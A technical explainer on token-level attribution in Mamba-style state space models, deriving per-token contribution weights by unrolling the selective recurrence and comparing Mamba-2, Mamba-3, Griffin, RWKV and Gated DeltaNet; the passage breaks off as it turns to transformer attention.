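# Token-level attribution in state space models: splitting Mamba's output into contributions from each input token

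## State space models and the attribution question

Token-level attribution divides a neural network's output among the pieces of input that produced it. These pieces are tokens (words or fragments of words) in a language model and small square patches in an image model. If a model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", an attribution gives each of the five words a share of the credit, and most people would expect "France" to get a large share.

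State space models are neural networks that process a sequence one position at a time, carrying a fixed-size memory from each position to the next. The best known is Mamba, which Gu and Dao introduced in *Mamba* (2023) as an alternative to the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. A transformer computes explicit weights between pairs of positions, and much of the work on attribution in transformers starts from those weights. Mamba doesn't compute these weights explicitly, so attribution methods have to derive each token's contribution from the recurrence that updates its memory.

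### From tokens to logits

A language model begins by replacing each token with a vector of numbers, its embedding. Each layer then computes an update and adds it to the vector at each position. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix with one row for every entry in its vocabulary. This produces the logits, one raw score per candidate for the next token, which the model then converts to probabilities. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes this sequence for a small Mamba model: embedding, Mamba layer, feed-forward network, linear map, logit, prediction. Only the Mamba layer moves information between positions.

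Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LATIM*, a decomposition method for Mamba, write the goal as a sum. The output vector at position $i$ should equal

$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} T_i(x_j)$$

where $T_i(x_j)$ is the contribution of token $j$, a vector with as many coordinates as the output. The dot product of that vector with one row of the final matrix then gives the token's direct contribution to one logit.

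An output can often be split among tokens in more than one way, even when the contributions must add up to it. If the output is $3a + 2b$, where $a$ comes from one token and $b$ from another, the obvious split is $3a$ and $2b$. But if the output is the product $ab$, with $a = 2$ and $b = 5$, there are several options. Setting either factor to zero removes the whole 10, so measuring contributions that way assigns 10 to each token, for a total of 20. Treating one factor as a fixed multiplier assigns all 10 to the other token, and an even split assigns 5 to each. Both of these add up to 10. Mamba layers contain many such products, and much of the disagreement between attribution methods comes from how they treat them.

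### A recurrence with fixed coefficients

Mamba grew out of an earlier design called S4, short for structured state space sequence model. S4 handles each channel separately, a channel being one coordinate of the layer's internal vector followed along the sequence. For one channel the computation is

$$h_t = \bar{A} h_{t-1} + \bar{B} x_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the channel's input at position $t$, a single number, and $h_t$ is the state, a list of $N$ numbers. $\bar{A}$ sets how much of the old state carries over, and $\bar{B}$ sets how the new input enters the state. $C$ combines the $N$ numbers into one output, $y_t$.

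The bars mark a conversion from continuous time. S4 starts from the differential equation $h'(t) = A h(t) + B x(t)$, a standard form in control engineering. Tokens arrive in discrete steps, so the layer needs a step size $\Delta$ and a rule for what the continuous system would do over one step. The conversion is called discretization. Gu and Dao give the zero-order hold as their example of a rule, which assumes that the input stays constant during the step:

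$$\bar{A} = \exp(\Delta A), \qquad \bar{B} = (\Delta A)^{-1}(\exp(\Delta A) - I)\,\Delta B$$

In the most common versions, $A$ is a diagonal matrix, so it is specified by $N$ numbers and the coordinates of the state never mix. When those numbers are negative, every diagonal entry of $\bar{A}$ lies between 0 and 1, and each coordinate of the state shrinks by its own constant fraction at every step.

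Attribution inside such a layer would be easy because the weight of an input depends only on how many steps ago it arrived. The whole layer is equivalent to a convolution, which slides one list of weights along the sequence. These fixed weights also make S4 weak on text. Gu and Dao tested this with a selective copying task, in which a model must reproduce certain tokens and ignore the random amounts of filler between them. A plain S4 layer reached 18.3% accuracy on its own and 56.4% inside the full Mamba block. A layer whose coefficients depend on the input reached 97.0% without the block and 99.8% with it.

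### Coefficients that depend on the input

That replacement layer is the selective state space model, or S6. Its equations look almost the same, but most of the coefficients now carry a position index:

$$h_t = \bar{A}_t h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t + D x_t$$

$$\bar{A}_t = \exp(\Delta_t A), \qquad \bar{B}_t = \Delta_t B_t$$

| Symbol | Role | Depends on the input? |
|---|---|---|
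| $\Delta_t$ | Step size, one number per channel | Yes |
| $A$ | Base decay rates | No, constant after training |
| $\bar{A}_t$ | Fraction of the old state that survives | Yes, through $\Delta_t$ |
| $B_t$ | How the input spreads over the $N$ state coordinates | Yes |
| $\bar{B}_t$ | The same, scaled by the step size | Yes, through $\Delta_t$ and $B_t$ |
| $C_t$ | How the layer reads the state | Yes |
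| $D$ | Direct path from $x_t$ to $y_t$ that bypasses the state | No |

Gu and Dao left $A$ constant because it acts only through the product $\Delta_t A$, so varying the step size already varies the decay. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) point out in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* that the layer computes the coefficients from all channels at the current position, then runs the recurrence separately in each channel. The channels share $B_t$ and $C_t$, but each has its own $\Delta_t$.

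Most of the selectivity comes from $\Delta_t$. The layer obtains it by applying a linear map to the current input and passing the result through softplus, $\ln(1 + e^v)$, which keeps it positive. A large $\Delta_t$ shrinks $\bar{A}_t$ towards zero and enlarges $\bar{B}_t$, so the old state largely disappears and the current token dominates. With $\Delta_t$ near zero the state passes through almost untouched and the current token barely registers. Gu and Dao prove that in the simplest case ($N = 1$, $A = -1$, $B = 1$) the zero-order hold turns the recurrence into the update of an older gated recurrent network,

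$$h_t = (1 - g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t x_t$$

where $g_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 computed from $x_t$. Writing and erasing are then two sides of a single decision.

The Mamba paper gives the zero-order hold as the formula for $\bar{B}_t$, but the released code for Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 uses the simpler $\Delta_t B_t$, as Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Mamba-3*. They call the simpler rule exponential-Euler and derive it from the continuous system, which nobody had done when the code came out. With $A = -1$ and $B = 1$, the zero-order hold and the simpler rule give similar values for a small step (0.095 and 0.1 when $\Delta = 0.1$) but very different values for a large one (0.86 and 2 when $\Delta = 2$). Contributions computed with the zero-order hold therefore do not add up to the model's output. Ali and colleagues use the rule in the code.

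For example, a channel might have a one-number state, with $A = -1$, $B_t = C_t = 1$ and $D = 0$. Three tokens arrive with values 2, 1 and 3, and the layer assigns them step sizes 1, 0.1 and 0.5.

- After the first token the state is $1 \times 2 = 2$.
- The second token has a small step, so the state keeps about 90% of its value and gains only 0.1, which gives 1.91.
- The third keeps about 61% of that and adds $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$, for a final state of 2.66.

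In a real layer, those step sizes are computed from the tokens. Doubling a token's value would change both its step size and the number being written, so the output would not simply double. The recurrence is therefore linear in its state, but the layer is not linear in its input.

A token's influence also does not have to fade with distance. Gu and Dao trained a two-layer Mamba on 256-token sequences to recall what had followed a token earlier in the sequence. It still answered perfectly on sequences of more than a million tokens.

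### The Mamba-1 block

The recurrence sits inside a larger unit, the block, and a Mamba model is mostly a stack of identical blocks. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, and Pitorro and Treviso both write the block out step by step. In order, it does the following:

1. **Projection.** Two matrices map the input vector at each position to two wider vectors, typically twice the original width. One of them, $x$, heads for the recurrence. The other, $z$, will become the gate.
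2. **Short causal convolution.** Within each channel, a weighted sum of the current value of $x$ and the few before it replaces the current value. "Causal" means that later positions play no part.
3. **SiLU.** Each number $v$ becomes $v \cdot \sigma(v)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. Large positive numbers pass nearly unchanged and large negative ones end up close to zero.
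4. **Selective SSM.** Small projections of the result supply $\Delta_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$, and the recurrence runs in every channel.
5. **Gate.** The block multiplies the recurrence's output, coordinate by coordinate, by SiLU($z$).
6. **Output projection.** A last matrix maps the product back to the original width, and the model adds it to the residual stream.

Several of these steps complicate attribution even before the state is considered. The convolution mixes token $j$ with the tokens just before it, so the input to the recurrence at position $j$ already depends on several tokens. SiLU is not additive, so applying it to this mixture gives a different result from applying it to each token's part and summing. The gate depends on the current token, so that token rescales everything that arrives from earlier ones.

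The number of separate recurrences is also a practical obstacle. Pitorro and Treviso mention a 370-million-parameter Mamba-1 model, small by current standards, with 48 layers and a model width of 1,024. The width doubles inside each block, so the model has 2,048 recurrences per layer and more than 98,000 in total.

### What Mamba-2 changes

Dao and Gu redesigned the layer mainly for speed. In Mamba-1, every channel has its own set of $N$ decay rates. Mamba-2 groups channels into heads, usually of 64 or 128 channels, and at each position uses a single decay number for every channel and state coordinate in a head. This makes the layer slightly less expressive, but the new algorithm runs two to eight times faster than Mamba's optimized scan and allows states at least eight times larger. The shared decay also simplifies attribution, since all the information in a head now fades at the same rate.

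Mamba-2's other relevant change makes attribution harder. Larger models tended to become unstable in training, so Dao and Gu added a normalization step between the gate and the output projection. Normalization rescales a vector according to the size of its entries, so each token's contribution is multiplied by a factor that depends on all the contributions together. An attribution method has to divide this additional product among the tokens. Mamba-2 also computes $\Delta_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from the block's input, in the same projection that produces $x$ and $z$, whereas Mamba-1 computes them after the convolution.

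Mamba-3 (Lahoti et al., March 2026) changes the recurrence. Each update includes the previous position's input as well as the current one, and the state behaves like a set of complex numbers, which rotate as well as shrink. These changes, together with some added bias terms, make the short convolution unnecessary. The recurrence is still linear in its state, so the problem of dividing that state among tokens remains.

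### Where these layers are in use

In 2025 and 2026, developers of large language models have mostly used Mamba layers in hybrids with a smaller number of attention layers. NVIDIA has committed most to this design. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family of models built mostly from alternating Mamba-2 and mixture-of-experts layers, with a few attention layers. A mixture-of-experts layer sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. NVIDIA uses few attention layers to save memory, since an attention layer stores data for every earlier token, whereas a Mamba-2 layer keeps a state of constant size. The smallest model, described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), has about 32 billion parameters and 64 Mamba heads per layer, while *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) has 550 billion parameters and 256 heads per layer. NVIDIA kept the design for the 120-billion and 30-billion-parameter models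 of *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), released in October 2026.

IBM adopted a hybrid architecture and then returned to transformers. Its Granite 4.0 hybrids, released in October 2025, combined Mamba-2 and transformer blocks in a ratio of nine to one. Soule and Bergmann report in *IBM Granite 4.0* that this reduced memory use by over 70% for long inputs and many simultaneous sessions. Six months later IBM released Granite 4.1, which it described as having a simpler architecture. Granite 4.1 is an ordinary dense transformer, according to IBM's *Granite 4.1 LLMs*, and so is Granite 4.2, according to Replicate's *granite 4.2 8b* page.

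In a hybrid model, an earlier token can influence the output through a Mamba state, through an attention layer, or through a path that alternates between the two. An attribution that covers only the Mamba layers accounts for only part of that influence.

### What "came from token j" could mean

Each Mamba layer in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* has 256 heads of 64 channels, with 128 state numbers per channel, so its state holds about 2.1 million numbers. The state stays this size whether the model has read ten tokens or a million. Gu and Dao describe the job of a sequence model as compressing context into a smaller state, and note that attention doesn't compress context because it stores everything. In a Mamba layer, each new token scales down the existing state and adds its own contribution, so no part of the state belongs to any particular token.

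The three-token example shows why it is hard to say how much of the final state came from any one token. The final state was 2.66. Because the recurrence only scales and adds, we can trace the value each token wrote and split the state exactly into 1.10 from the first token, 0.06 from the second and 1.50 from the third. But if we delete the second token and run the other two with the same step sizes, the state is 2.71. The second token added 0.06 but also erased 0.12 of what the first had left, so its presence lowered the total by about 0.05. Both 0.06 and -0.05 are therefore correct measures of the second token's contribution.

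## Unrolling the recurrence into one weight per earlier token

We calculated the 0.06 that the second token added to the state by tracking each token's contribution. The same method works for a sequence of any length and gives each earlier token one numerical weight in each later output. Ali and colleagues derived these weights for Mamba by unrolling the recurrence, which means substituting each state into the equation for the next one until only the inputs are left.

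### From states to weights

Consider one channel, without the direct path $D$ and with an empty state at the start, $h_0 = 0$. The first three states are

$$h_1 = \bar{B}_1 x_1$$

$$h_2 = \bar{A}_2 \bar{B}_1 x_1 + \bar{B}_2 x_2$$

$$h_3 = \bar{A}_3 \bar{A}_2 \bar{B}_1 x_1 + \bar{A}_3 \bar{B}_2 x_2 + \bar{B}_3 x_3$$

Every step multiplies the terms already in the state by one more $\bar{A}$ and adds a new term. By position $i$, the term from token $j$ carries the factors $\bar{A}_{j+1}$ through $\bar{A}_i$. Multiplying the state by $C_i$ gives the output:

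$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = C_i \left( \prod_{k=j+1}^{i} \bar{A}_k \right) \bar{B}_j$$

When $j = i$, the product is empty and equals 1. A direct path, if the layer has one, adds $D$ only to $\alpha_{ii}$. The input to the recurrence is $x_j$, which the short convolution has already mixed with its neighbours, and $y_i$ is the output before the gate.

The weight has three factors. $\bar{B}_j$ sets how strongly token $j$ contributes to each state coordinate, the product in the middle is the fraction of that contribution left at position $i$, and $C_i$ sets how the layer combines the state coordinates into its output at $i$. $\bar{B}_j$ depends only on the layer's input at position $j$ and $C_i$ only on its input at position $i$, but the product depends on the inputs at every position after $j$, up to and including $i$.

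Ali and colleagues use a counting task to show what the survival factor makes possible. Given a string of zeros and ones, the layer must output the length of the current run of ones. If we ignore discretization and set $\bar{A}_t = x_t$ and $\bar{B}_t = C_t = 1$, the recurrence solves the task because the survival factor stays at 1 while the run continues and drops to 0 at the first zero. They prove that a single attention head with scalar queries, keys and values can't compute this function for sequences of more than two tokens.

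For a sequence of $L$ tokens, the weights form an $L \times L$ matrix with zeros above the diagonal, which Ali and colleagues call a hidden attention matrix. Explaining output $i$ requires only row $i$, which can be computed in one pass from token $i$ back to the first token. The weight of token $i$ is $C_i \bar{B}_i$. Multiplying $C_i$ by $\bar{A}_i$ and then by $\bar{B}_{i-1}$ gives the weight of token $i-1$, and each step further back adds the next $\bar{A}$ to the product before multiplying by that token's $\bar{B}$.

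Since $\bar{A}$ is diagonal, the state coordinates never interact, and each weight is a sum over the $N$ coordinates:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \sum_{m=1}^{N} C_i[m] \left( \prod_{k=j+1}^{i} \bar{A}_k[m,m] \right) \bar{B}_j[m]$$

Each channel therefore has $N$ tables, which add up to a single table. Ali and colleagues compare Vision Mamba-Tiny, a small image model with 384 channels per layer, to a transformer of similar size with three attention heads per layer. They estimate that a Mamba layer has about $100N$ times as many tables as an attention layer.

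### The survival factor as an exponential

Because $\bar{A}_k = \exp(\Delta_k A)$ and $A$ is a constant diagonal matrix, the product simplifies to a single exponential:

$$\prod_{k=j+1}^{i} \bar{A}_k = \exp\!\left( A \sum_{k=j+1}^{i} \Delta_k \right)$$

The fraction of a token's contribution that remains in the state therefore depends on the sum of the step sizes of the tokens after it. With $A = -1$, a hundred later tokens with a step size of 0.01 each leave 37% of the contribution, whereas a single token with a step size of 3 leaves 5%.

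In the 2024 preprint by Ali and colleagues, a misplaced bracket in this formula puts $A$ outside the exponential. Because $A$ is negative, older contributions would then grow and change sign. For example, if $A = -1$ and the step sizes add up to 2.08, the correct factor is $\exp(-2.08) = 0.125$, but the preprint's expression gives $-8$. Their 2025 ACL version has $A$ inside the exponential. *DeciMamba* (Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for running Mamba on longer inputs than it was trained on, also gives the correct form.

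### A zero output with large contributions

A three-token example shows how weights and contributions differ. Suppose the state has one coordinate and $D = 0$. The inputs are 4, 1 and −1, the write factors are 1, 2 and 1, and the decay factors are $\bar{A}_2 = 0.5$ and $\bar{A}_3 = 0.25$. The layer multiplies the last state by $C_3 = 2$ to produce the output.

The first state is 4. The second keeps half of that and adds 2, which makes 4 again. The third keeps a quarter of the second and subtracts 1, which leaves 0. The output $y_3$ is therefore 0 as well. Unrolled, the same output looks like this:

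| Token | Input | Write | Survive | Read | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.125 | 2 | 0.25 | +1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

All three tokens contributed to position 3 through this channel, but their contributions cancelled, so they can't be detected from the output or the state alone.

A token's contribution is its weight times its input, so the weight alone is not an attribution. In the table, token 1 has a quarter of token 2's weight, but its input is four times as large, so the two contribute equally. All these contributions are calculated with the coefficients held fixed. Deleting token 2 would also remove its decay factor of 0.5, so token 1 would contribute more.

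### Signed weights that don't sum to one

In standard attention, the weights in a row are positive and add up to one, so they can be read as shares. Mamba's weights have neither property. In the example they add up to 3.25, and nothing in the architecture fixes that total. This caused a problem for *Differential Mamba* (Schneider, Zimerman and Nachmani, 2025), which adapts a noise-reduction technique from transformers that subtracts one attention map from another. Softmax keeps both maps between 0 and 1, but the outputs of two selective SSMs can differ in scale, so the method needed an added normalization step.

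The step size and the entries of $\bar{A}$ are always positive, so a negative weight can only come from $B_j$ or $C_i$. The sign of a contribution depends on both the weight and the input. Researchers' plots of the table omit much of this information. Ali and colleagues take absolute values and rescale them to a common range, which shows where the weights are large but not whether two tokens reinforce or oppose each other. Ben-Kish and colleagues divide each absolute weight by the total for its row. In the example, this would give the three tokens 8%, 31% and 62%, although the first two contribute the same amount.

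Within one state coordinate, later tokens can only shrink what an earlier token wrote. But the token's weight for a whole Mamba-1 channel can change sign and grow in magnitude, because the channel's coordinates decay at different rates. Suppose a token's product of write and read is +3 in one coordinate and −2 in another, and these coordinates keep 50% and 90% of their values at each step. If the layer reads the state the same way each time, the token's weight starts at +1, falls to −0.3 after one step and reaches −0.87 after two. With the same fixed read, this can't happen in Mamba-2, because all coordinates in a head share one decay.

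### How fast old tokens fade

The survival factor suggests that Mamba should favour recent tokens. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, prove a version of this. They measure influence by the derivative $|\partial y_t / \partial x_s|$, which is how much the output at position $t$ responds to a small change in the input at position $s$. If the inputs are bounded, the coefficients vary smoothly and every diagonal entry of $\bar{A}$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, then

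$$\left| \frac{\partial y_t}{\partial x_s} \right| = O\!\left( e^{-\kappa (t-s)} \right), \qquad \kappa = \Theta\!\left( \log \frac{1}{A_{\max}} \right)$$

where $A_{\max}$ is the largest diagonal entry of any $\bar{A}$. Influence therefore falls at least exponentially with distance.

This derivative differs from the weight $\alpha_{ts}$ because changing $x_s$ also changes the coefficients at position $s$. But token $s$'s entire effect within the layer passes through the state $h_s$, and the same product of $\bar{A}$ factors then shrinks it, so the theorem's argument also applies to the weights.

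How much the theorem limits a real model depends on $A_{\max}$. If this largest entry is 0.999999, the bound allows a contribution to keep half its size for almost 700,000 tokens. *Sessa* (Horbatko, 2026), which proposes an architecture with attention inside a recurrent loop, gives a more precise condition under which the survival factor falls exponentially with distance: the average step size over the interval must stay above some fixed positive number. If the model can produce a long run of tokens with step sizes near zero, older content passes through almost intact. This is how a small Mamba could recall a token from a million positions earlier in Gu and Dao's test. Such recall depends on the layer distinguishing filler from relevant tokens, which Horbatko notes can fail when the two have similar representations.

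Trained language models show the bias. Wang and colleagues plotted the logarithm of influence against distance for Mamba models of several sizes and found roughly straight lines, both at initialization and throughout training. A straight line here means exponential decay, and its presence before training suggests that the models don't simply learn it from text. Wang and colleagues also hid a false statement in long documents and asked two models to retrieve it. Mistral-7B, a transformer, did about equally well wherever the statement was, while Mamba-Codestral-7B did better when it was near the end.

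Their most dramatic result comes from images. They fed small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, which has ten classes, to several models as sequences of 1,024 pixels, with the token for classification at the end. Replacing 32 of the pixels with noise gave these accuracies:

| Model | No noise | Noise in first 32 | Noise in last 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 67.4% | 65.8% | 12.6% |
| RWKV | 47.4% | 46.6% | 15.0% |
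| H3 | 65.4% | 65.4% | 56.9% |
| Transformer | 58.0% | 44.7% | 53.5% |

Mamba's accuracy fell almost to chance when the noisy pixels came last and barely changed when they came first. Unusual inputs can produce large step sizes that erase the rest of the image from the model's state, so some of that drop may come from erasure rather than from the weight on the noisy pixels. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

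*Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) reports better recall for items near the end of a sequence than for items in the middle, and attributes this to newer inputs having gone through fewer decay steps. The paper treats an input's contribution as proportional to $A^{t-j}$, with the distance as the exponent, which is exact only when every step decays the state equally. It also tests recall with random distractor tokens inserted between the sequence and the question, and concludes that recency is not an absolute feature of the architecture, which fits Horbatko's condition.

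The length of the training sequences also matters. Ben-Kish and colleagues trained a 130-million-parameter Mamba to find a passkey in texts of about 2,000 tokens and examined the weight table of layer 17. At the training length, the table was dense. At 16,000 tokens, the weights linking the last outputs to the first inputs had nearly vanished because of the sum of step sizes. In layers 16 and 17, which handle long-range information, this sum started small but grew exponentially with input length. In the other layers, it started large and grew linearly, which does little harm because those layers work locally.

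They also measured the average distance from the last output back to the input tokens, weighting each token's distance by the absolute value of its contribution weight. In models with 80 million parameters, this average grew with input length but fell sharply as a share of it. *LongMamba* (2025) finds the same failure in individual channels. Some channels reach back across the whole training length, but none of these reaches across a full input of 16,000 tokens.

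DeciMamba, the remedy that Ben-Kish and colleagues propose, drops tokens before they enter the layers with the longest reach. It treats step size as a measure of importance and keeps the tokens with the largest step sizes, averaged over channels. This is a reasonable filter, since a token with a step size near zero writes almost nothing to the state. It would be a crude attribution, though, because a large step size also erases earlier tokens and doesn't determine whether any later position will read what the token wrote.

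An old token can also have a low weight because the layer wrote little of it into the state. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) studied this in two Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a person's name, then a phone book, then a request for that person's number. Since the name came first, the model could in principle ignore every other entry, so the limited size of the state shouldn't have been an obstacle. Accuracy still declined as the phone book grew. Putting the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books.

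They then ran the model on the version without the extra word, but with the step sizes for the phone number, about ten tokens, copied from the version with it. Accuracy rose almost to the level of the version with the word, and the reverse swap lowered it to the level of the version without it. Scaling up the same step sizes by a constant factor brought accuracy close to 100%, and shrinking them brought it close to zero. Raising a token's step size increases its write factor and also erases more of what came before, so this intervention changes the weights of earlier entries too. It still shows that a few step sizes can determine whether the model answers correctly.

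The model often gets these step sizes wrong because a layer computes a token's step size from that token's current representation, which can reflect the token's relevance only after earlier layers have added this information. With the flag, a simple classifier could detect relevance in the representation after one or two layers. Without it, detection took nearly ten layers to level off, and the step sizes lagged several layers further behind. By then, some of the layers that matter most for retrieval had already updated their states.

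### Fixed and data-controlled mixing

Unrolling S4, whose coefficients are fixed, gives a much simpler weight:

$$\alpha_{ij} = C \bar{A}^{\,i-j} \bar{B}$$

The table is therefore the same for every text, and anyone with the trained parameters can compute it in advance. Within the layer, doubling an input doubles its contribution, and setting an input to zero changes the output by exactly that contribution, so all the reasonable definitions of a contribution give the same value.

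Ali and colleagues divide sequence layers according to whether the input affects this mixing. S4 and some of its relatives mix tokens in a fixed pattern. GSS and Hyena, two later designs, keep the fixed pattern but multiply it by input-dependent gates that each act on one position at a time. In a selective SSM, the mixing between positions itself depends on the input. In *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024), Wolf, Zimerman and Ali call a layer an attention layer only if its table of mixing weights changes with the input, because any mixing operation can be approximated by such a table.

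This dependence complicates attribution. The equation $y = \alpha x$ holds exactly for the input that produced $\alpha$, but a different input produces a different $\alpha$. For products like those in the earlier $ab$ example, unrolling treats every coefficient as a fixed multiplier and gives all the credit to $x_j$. A token whose only effect is to erase the state therefore gets no credit for doing so.

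The table also gives little information about how the layer works internally. Horbatko notes that any causal linear map on a finite sequence has such a table, whether it reads earlier positions directly, as attention does, or passes information along a chain of states, as Mamba does.

### Mamba-2 as attention without softmax

The derivation used only the fact that each new state is a linear function of the previous one, so it also holds when $\bar{A}$ is not diagonal. Dao and Gu derive the same formula for arbitrary transition matrices and show that the resulting tables belong to a known family, the semiseparable matrices, in which any block on or below the diagonal has rank at most $N$, the number of state coordinates. However many later outputs and earlier inputs we pick, the rows of weights between them are linear combinations of at most $N$ patterns, because everything that passes from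 the earlier positions to the later ones has to go through $N$ numbers.

As a result, when the state has a single coordinate, all later outputs weight the earlier tokens in the same proportions. In the three-token example, token 2 has four times the weight of token 1 at position 2, and it still does at position 3. The third token can shrink both weights or reverse both signs, but it can't change their ratio. With more coordinates, the read factor can weight parts of the state differently, which can change how the earlier tokens rank.

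In Mamba-2, the decay at each position is a single number $a_t$ for the whole head. It can therefore move to the front of the formula:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \left( a_i\, a_{i-1} \cdots a_{j+1} \right) C_i^{\top} \bar{B}_j$$

The second part has the same form as the comparison between a query and a key in attention, with $C_i$ as the query and $\bar{B}_j$ as the key. Dao and Gu write the whole layer as

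$$Y = (L \circ QK^{\top})\,V$$

where $L$ holds the products of decays, $V$ holds the inputs to the recurrence and $\circ$ means multiplying entry by entry. This is linear attention, a variant of attention without softmax, with an extra factor for decay. Dao and Gu call the correspondence state space duality: the same layer can run as a recurrence, whose cost grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, or as a table, whose cost grows with its square.

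Attribution requires fewer tables because all channels in a head share one. A layer of Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 256 heads of 64 channels, has 256 tables rather than 16,384.

### Griffin and RWKV

Wolf and colleagues extended the derivation to several other architectures. Griffin is a language model whose recurrence updates each coordinate separately:

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + \sqrt{1 - a_t^2}\; g_t\, x_t$$

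Both the decay $a_t$ and the input gate $g_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the current input. Unrolling gives

$$\alpha_{ij} = \left( \prod_{k=j+1}^{i} a_k \right) \sqrt{1 - a_j^2}\; g_j$$

The weights here have no separate read factor and are all positive, so each contribution has the same sign as its input. As in Mamba, a token that erases more of the state can also write to it more strongly, but here the square root causes this.

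RWKV keeps two running sums, one of weighted values and one of the weights alone, and divides the first by the second. In the version that Wolf and colleagues analyse, an earlier token's weight is proportional to $e^{k_j - (i-1-j)w}$, where $k_j$ depends on the input and $w$ is a learned constant. The current token's weight is proportional to $e^{k_i + u}$, where $u$ is another constant. The exponentials make the weights positive and the division makes them add up to one, as in softmax attention. Recurrent models can therefore have normalized weights, but Mamba lacks the division that would produce them. RWKV's decay in this version depends only on distance, so an intervening token can reduce an earlier token's share only by adding to the total.

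### Gated DeltaNet, where a token can erase selectively

In Mamba-2, forgetting affects everything in a head equally. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, designed a layer that can also remove a particular item. Lahoti and colleagues list it alongside Mamba-2 as a layer that developers have built into large hybrid models. Its state is a matrix $S_t$ that stores values under keys:

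$$S_t = a_t\, S_{t-1} \left( I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top} \right) + \beta_t v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

Here $k_t$, $v_t$ and $q_t$ are the key, value and query of the current token, $a_t$ is an overall decay and $\beta_t$ is the writing strength. The bracket removes part of what the state holds under the current key, and the last term stores the new value there.

The transition matrix isn't diagonal, but the update is still linear in the state. Writing $M_t = a_t (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top})$, the unrolled output is

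$$o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \left( \beta_j\, k_j^{\top} M_{j+1} M_{j+2} \cdots M_i\, q_i \right) v_j$$

The part in brackets is a single number, so each earlier token again has one weight, but the survival factor can no longer be written as the exponential of a sum. It now depends on the order of the matrices and the similarity between keys. With keys of length 1, no overall decay and full writing strength, a later token with the same key erases the earlier value completely, while one with a perpendicular key leaves it unchanged.

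When two keys partly overlap, the second token can give the first a nonzero weight that it would not otherwise have. Suppose the first key is $(1, 0)$, the second is $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the query is $(0, 1)$. The query doesn't match the first key at all, so if it came straight after the first token, that token's weight would be 0. After the second token's partial deletion, the first token's weight is −0.48.

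Yang and colleagues' retrieval tests suggest that both kinds of forgetting are useful. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters, including a DeltaNet without uniform decay. Uniform decay loses old information, and on a simple passkey test with 8,000 tokens of context, DeltaNet scored 98.8%, Gated DeltaNet 91.8% and Mamba-2 30.4%. But a memory without uniform decay fills up with irrelevant material, and when the models had to find a number in 4,000 tokens of text, DeltaNet scored 18.6%, Mamba-2 56.2% and Gated DeltaNet 92.2%.

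*DeltaTrace* (2026) describes an attribution method that covers this layer. The method passes contributions backward through the memory updates and assigns some of the credit to the keys and gates instead of all of it to the stored values.

### Mamba-3, where a token enters twice

Without its rotations, the recurrence that Lahoti and colleagues propose for Mamba-3 is

$$h_t = a_t \left[ h_{t-1} + (1 - \lambda_t)\Delta_t\, u_{t-1} \right] + \lambda_t \Delta_t\, u_t, \qquad u_t = B_t x_t$$

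Here $u_t$ is the current input spread over the state coordinates, $a_t = \exp(\Delta_t A_t)$ is the decay, and $\lambda_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. Each token now enters the state once at its own position and again one position later. Collecting both terms gives its weight in any later output:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \left( \prod_{k=j+1}^{i} a_k \right) \left[ \lambda_j \Delta_j + (1 - \lambda_{j+1}) \Delta_{j+1} \right] C_i^{\top} B_j \qquad (i > j)$$

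The survival factor is the same as in Mamba-2, but the write strength in square brackets depends partly on the following token. If $\lambda$ is always 0.5, a token with a step size of 0.1 followed by one with a step size of 1 has a write strength of 0.55, compared with 0.1 in Mamba-2. The second token's large step still shrinks the first token's contribution through $a_{j+1}$, but it also adds to the first token's write strength. If $\lambda$ is always 1, the formula reduces to that of Mamba-2.

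Mamba-3 also has an optional version that handles several inputs and outputs per channel. Lahoti and colleagues show that this version is equivalent to a sum of ordinary recurrences, so unrolling works for it too.

The rotations affect the sign of the weights. Mamba-3 groups the state coordinates into pairs and, at each step, rotates every pair by an angle that depends on the input. These rotations appear between $C_i$ and $B_j$ in the formula. Within a pair, successive angles add up, just as the step sizes do in the exponent. Lahoti and colleagues illustrate this with parity, the task of checking whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. If every 1 rotates the state by 180 degrees, it reverses the sign of everything already stored, and the final sign gives the answer. An early token's contribution can then switch sign many times without shrinking.

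## Why attention analysis for transformers does not apply directly

Unrolling Mamba gives a table of weights with the same layout as a transformer's attention matrix, but the many tools researchers already had for analysing attention matrices rely on properties that Mamba's weights mostly lack. When Mamba appeared, researchers were also still arguing about how much attention weights explain in transformers, which do have those properties.

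### From attention weights to contributions

Each attention head in a transformer computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. The weight of token $j$ at position $i$ is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

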